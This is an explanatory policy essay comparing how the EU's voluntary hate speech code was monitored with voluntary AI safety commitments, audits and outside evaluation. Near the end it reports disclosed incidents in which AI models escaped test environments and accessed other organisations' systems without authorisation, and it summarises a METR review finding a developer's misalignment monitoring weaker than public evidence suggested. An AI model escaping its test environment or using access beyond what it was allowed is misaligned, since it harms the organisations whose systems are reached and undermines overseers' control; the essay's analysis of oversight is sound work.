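A test based on notices covers a small part of moderation. Social Media Today reports that, according to TikTok, 96.3% of the content it removed for breaking its rules came down before any user reported it. When the Commission and the Board recognised the code, they encouraged the companies to publish more, including how many people illegal posts reach before removal and how recommendation algorithms contribute to that reach. The European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) makes clear that these were recommendations, so the companies may ignore them.

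The DSA has also produced other kinds of evidence. It allows users to take disputes with platforms to certified independent bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions are not binding. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) describes a transparency report which found that platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube were systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies, which is different from failing to apply criminal law. Even so, the complaints came from users, mainly in France, followed by Belgium and Italy, and no platform had approved the complainants.

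The Slovak organisation digiQ found a wide gap between how platforms handled reports from expert organisations and from ordinary users. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal posts reported through channels for expert organisations. When digiQ reported illegal posts through the mechanism open to all users, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them. TikTok took a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the posts online.

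The Commission has gone beyond voluntary promises on reporting tools. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. Meta offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding, with four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission can fine Meta for breaking these commitments, whereas no company risks a fine for missing the code's 24-hour target.

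The 2026 audits are the first that could test that target against a completed monitoring round. Not all of them were public by 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) surveyed the year's filings in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They found that child safety dominated, and noted that the documents do not show whether the companies are keeping users safe.

Another reason for caution is that the companies choose their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative marks in areas that the Commission was investigating, and X then switched to another firm. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that FTI had been harsher than EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out most of the early audits. X may have switched for other reasons, but an auditor that wants to keep a client has an incentive to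 be lenient.

### Voluntary in name only?

The Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee argue, in reports from 2025 and 2026, that the EU's codes are voluntary in name only. They say a company cannot realistically refuse to sign when the authority inviting it can also fine it 6% of its turnover. The Commission rejects this. Its Opinion repeats that companies are free to choose whether to take part and that the DSA's obligations take precedence over any code.

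Recital 104 gives the American objection some support, since a company that refuses to join must at least be ready to explain why. But companies can still refuse. Pinterest is large enough for the DSA's strictest duties and has never signed the hate speech code. Joining also brings more scrutiny, because auditors then check the company's promises as well as its legal duties. YouTube received a negative mark over only two late notices.

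X is the best test of both positions. In May 2023, while still called Twitter, it left the EU's code on disinformation, a separate voluntary agreement that covers areas including political advertising and cooperation with fact-checkers. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, publicly warned that the company could run but not hide. His remark is good evidence for the American view of how officials regarded the code. Since 1 July 2025, the disinformation code has had the same status under the DSA as the hate speech code. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* does not list X among the services the disinformation code covers.

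The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023, partly over its handling of illegal content and disinformation. Two years later, it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. It did not fine X for leaving the disinformation code. The investigation covered X's handling of illegal content even though X was still a member of the hate speech code.

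X probably stayed in the hate speech code because it had little to gain by leaving. The DSA would still oblige it to process the same notices, and the code mainly adds a modest time target and a few weeks of tests. By contrast, most disinformation is lawful, so leaving the disinformation code freed X from detailed commitments, such as the one on fact-checkers, that the DSA does not impose directly.

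## What the code's record suggests for voluntary AI codes

Since 2023, AI developers have also made voluntary promises at the request of governments. Three sets of these are similar enough to the hate speech code to compare with it, though they deal with risks that are much harder to observe than an illegal post.

### Three sets of commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what their models can do, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and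 executives of six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, but creates no new regulatory requirements.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies write their own frameworks, and the commitments don't provide for anyone to check them. The EU now asks for a similar framework in its own code, which is backed by a regulator.

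That code covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and underlie services such as ChatGPT. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, two months late because the parties disagreed on its substance, as Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first 26 signatories. Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation. According to an online encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026.

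The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties on developers of these models have applied to both signatories and non-signatories since 2 August 2025. A year later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, gained the power to enforce those duties. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

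### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The White House did not arrange monitoring rounds like the EU's, so outside researchers devised their own test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

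The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only they had tested their models for every risk on the White House's list.

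A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Other scores were too high. Eight companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio even though they make no models that produce them. Without those points, the average falls to about 50%.

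The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The hate speech figures don't establish cause and effect either, but they at least include a first measurement from 2016 to compare with later ones.

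### Promises that can be counted, and targets that are too low

The 24-hour promise in the hate speech code was valuable because the results could show whether a company had kept it. Much of the White House text can't be checked this way. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what would count as doing so. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements, partly because of such wording. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

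This lesson applies to AI too, but mainly to procedures. A developer can promise to publish a safety report before it releases a model, or to give outside testers a month with it, and anyone can check the dates. The safety chapter of the EU's AI code sets some deadlines of this kind, such as five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but a developer can meet such deadlines even if its model is dangerous.

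Voluntary AI codes can also share the hate speech code's problem of setting a target that every company meets. In the White House study, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise anyway.

The range of AI models that a promise covers can also become outdated. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the best one the signatory itself had produced. Under that wording, the commitments don't cover a new model far stronger than GPT-4 if the company has already produced an even stronger one.

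The revised hate speech code gives platforms a higher percentage to aim for, but a percentage target does not suit the gravest AI risks. A platform that reviews 67% of test notices within a day can still deal with the rest later, whereas a developer loses its model weights if even one attempt to steal them succeeds. Thresholds of the kind companies promised in Seoul suit these risks better, but a company that sets its own threshold can also raise it when a model comes close to it.

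### Who tests, and on whose terms

Civil society groups could run shadow tests without asking the platforms, because anyone can report a post and see whether it disappears. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model by giving it prompts and recording the answers. But they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, examine the developer's security or see how the developer monitors its own systems, and the most important AI commitments concern these things.

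A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how much depends on that permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. The three METR researchers worked solely from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers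 changed none of their conclusions.

A few days before the review appeared, Anthropic offered better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

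That may be a good reason, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, but readers must still take much of the assessment on trust. INACH, by contrast, could publish its own count of the 2025 hate speech tests. The case for outside testing therefore applies to AI too, but outside testers lack the same means of doing it independently. The closest substitute is the AI Office's new power to obtain access to models, which only the regulator can use, not civil society groups.

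Company influence over the tests is a greater problem for AI than it was for hate speech. Under the revised hate speech code, platforms approve the testers and can dispute individual notices. AI developers choose their evaluators and also control most of the evidence. Anthropic's criteria sensibly require that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses them. The 2026 accord calls for an independent auditor but creates no legal duty to pick a demanding one. Even in the White House study, companies could raise or lower their scores by deciding what to publish.

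Signatories of the EU's AI code also have a say in what it means. Most have joined a taskforce meant to promote a consistent interpretation of the code, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The AI Office chairs the taskforce and can fine companies that break the underlying law, so companies have less control than under the hate speech code. Outside evaluators and civil society groups would have more reason to trust the taskforce's interpretations if it published its reasoning.

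### Code first or law first

The hate speech code came six years before the Digital Services Act. For general-purpose AI, the law came first. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Commission then produced a code of practice under Article 56 of the Act.

The order changes the effect of refusing to sign. Telegram took on no new duties when it stayed out of the hate speech code in 2016, whereas Meta must comply with the AI Act whether it signs or not. Signing brings some advantages. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and adds that they will benefit from "increased trust". A company that opts out of a chapter can't use the code to show that it complies with that part of the law. Bristows' *EU AI Act general purpose AI code of practice compliance tools published* also describes an informal grace period for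 signatories, which ended on 2 August 2026.

The hate speech code's record supports this arrangement. Platforms improved most in 2017, when Germany was preparing and passing a law with heavy fines, so backing a voluntary code with binding law probably helps it work. But the AI Office has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether signatories behave better than companies that refused to sign. The EU can also postpone a law after adopting it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that an amending law delayed the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

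The American codes are closer to the EU code as it stood in 2016. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. Three years later, in Mascellino's paraphrase, the accord's signatories accepted only that it "may eventually make sense" to turn its measures into law. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. But the platforms in 2016 faced a real prospect of legislation, while the AI companies signed an agreement with a president who opposes new safety rules, so the accord puts much less pressure on them.

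### Rare harms and frequent ones

Illegal hate speech has a legal definition and is common enough that testers found thousands of examples in six weeks, which made it possible to calculate a removal rate. Severe AI harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are rare or have not happened, so there is no comparable rate.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that developers release 100 models without a catastrophe, and that each release carried the same independent 3% risk of one. The chance of such a clean record would be:

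0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

A risk of 3% per release would therefore not show up in the record about one time in twenty, although few people would accept a risk that high. Models also become more capable, so the safety of earlier ones is an unreliable guide to the next. Evaluators have to judge arguments about what a model could do and whether the safeguards would hold, which is much slower and more open to dispute than checking whether a post is still online.

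Mistakes are also harder to correct in AI. A developer cannot recall stolen model weights, whereas a platform that wrongly leaves a post up can remove it the next day, though people may have seen it by then. Over the first three monitoring rounds of the hate speech code, companies had about a year to improve from a very poor start. Developers under an AI code for catastrophic risks cannot count on having that much room for error.

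Near misses may provide some of the missing cases. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. Counting such incidents would give outsiders a figure to track over time, but a company could improve that figure by reporting fewer of them, just as companies under the hate speech code could improve theirs by classing notices as errors.

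For everyday harms, the comparison is much closer, and the methods of the shadow tests would transfer almost unchanged. Testers can ask a chatbot 500 times, in several languages, to write incitement against a minority, and calculate how often it complies. They can repeat the test when the developer does not expect it.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Platform regulation and AI regulation now overlap in EU law. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for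 designation. OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to comply.

OpenAI will then have to assess risks, reduce them and pay for audits, as the largest social media platforms must. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) adds that such services must give researchers access to their data. These duties for a chatbot go well beyond anything in the hate speech code.

The designation does not make OpenAI a signatory of that code. It covers ChatGPT as a service available to the public, so it gives nobody a right to examine a model that OpenAI is still developing. Such examination depends on the AI Act and on whatever access OpenAI allows. It is also unclear how tests based on notices would work when an answer appears in one person's private conversation and the next person may get a different one. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect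 that many questions will be answered only as the Commission's supervision develops.

### Three views of soft law for AI

Supporters of voluntary AI commitments value their speed. When the Biden White House announced the 2023 commitments, it emphasised that the companies would carry them out immediately and presented them as one step towards responsible AI. Wang and colleagues, though critical of the results, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and can apply across countries with different legal systems. The hate speech code partly supports the case for voluntary measures, since it inspired several duties in the DSA. But legislators can learn from a code only if someone records what happens under it. The monitoring rounds did this imperfectly, and the White House commitments did not provide for it. The accord's call for outside auditors is an improvement, though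 its usefulness will depend on what they can publish.

A second view is that voluntary codes make companies look better than they are and delay legislation. Wang and colleagues warn that an AI company's public promise can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. The hate speech code offers a parallel for the claim about delay, because Jourová cited good results in 2018 when she said that further EU legislation was unlikely. Trump's remarks about the accord are similar. Neither case proves that a law would have come sooner without a code, and in Europe the DSA followed four years after Jourová's statement.

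Critics of the third kind fear that governments use voluntary codes to obtain what they could not lawfully order. Bukovská, Kuczerawy and EDRi made this argument about the hate speech code, not about AI. The most similar objection from an AI developer came from Meta, which refused to sign the EU's AI code and complained that it went far beyond the AI Act. Meta's objection is weaker, because it was able to refuse and companies can challenge a fine under the Act in court. Most AI commitments also concern security and dangerous capabilities, so they do not take away any user's right to speak. The critics' original objection would apply almost in full if a government used a voluntary code to influence what chatbots may say about religion or politics.
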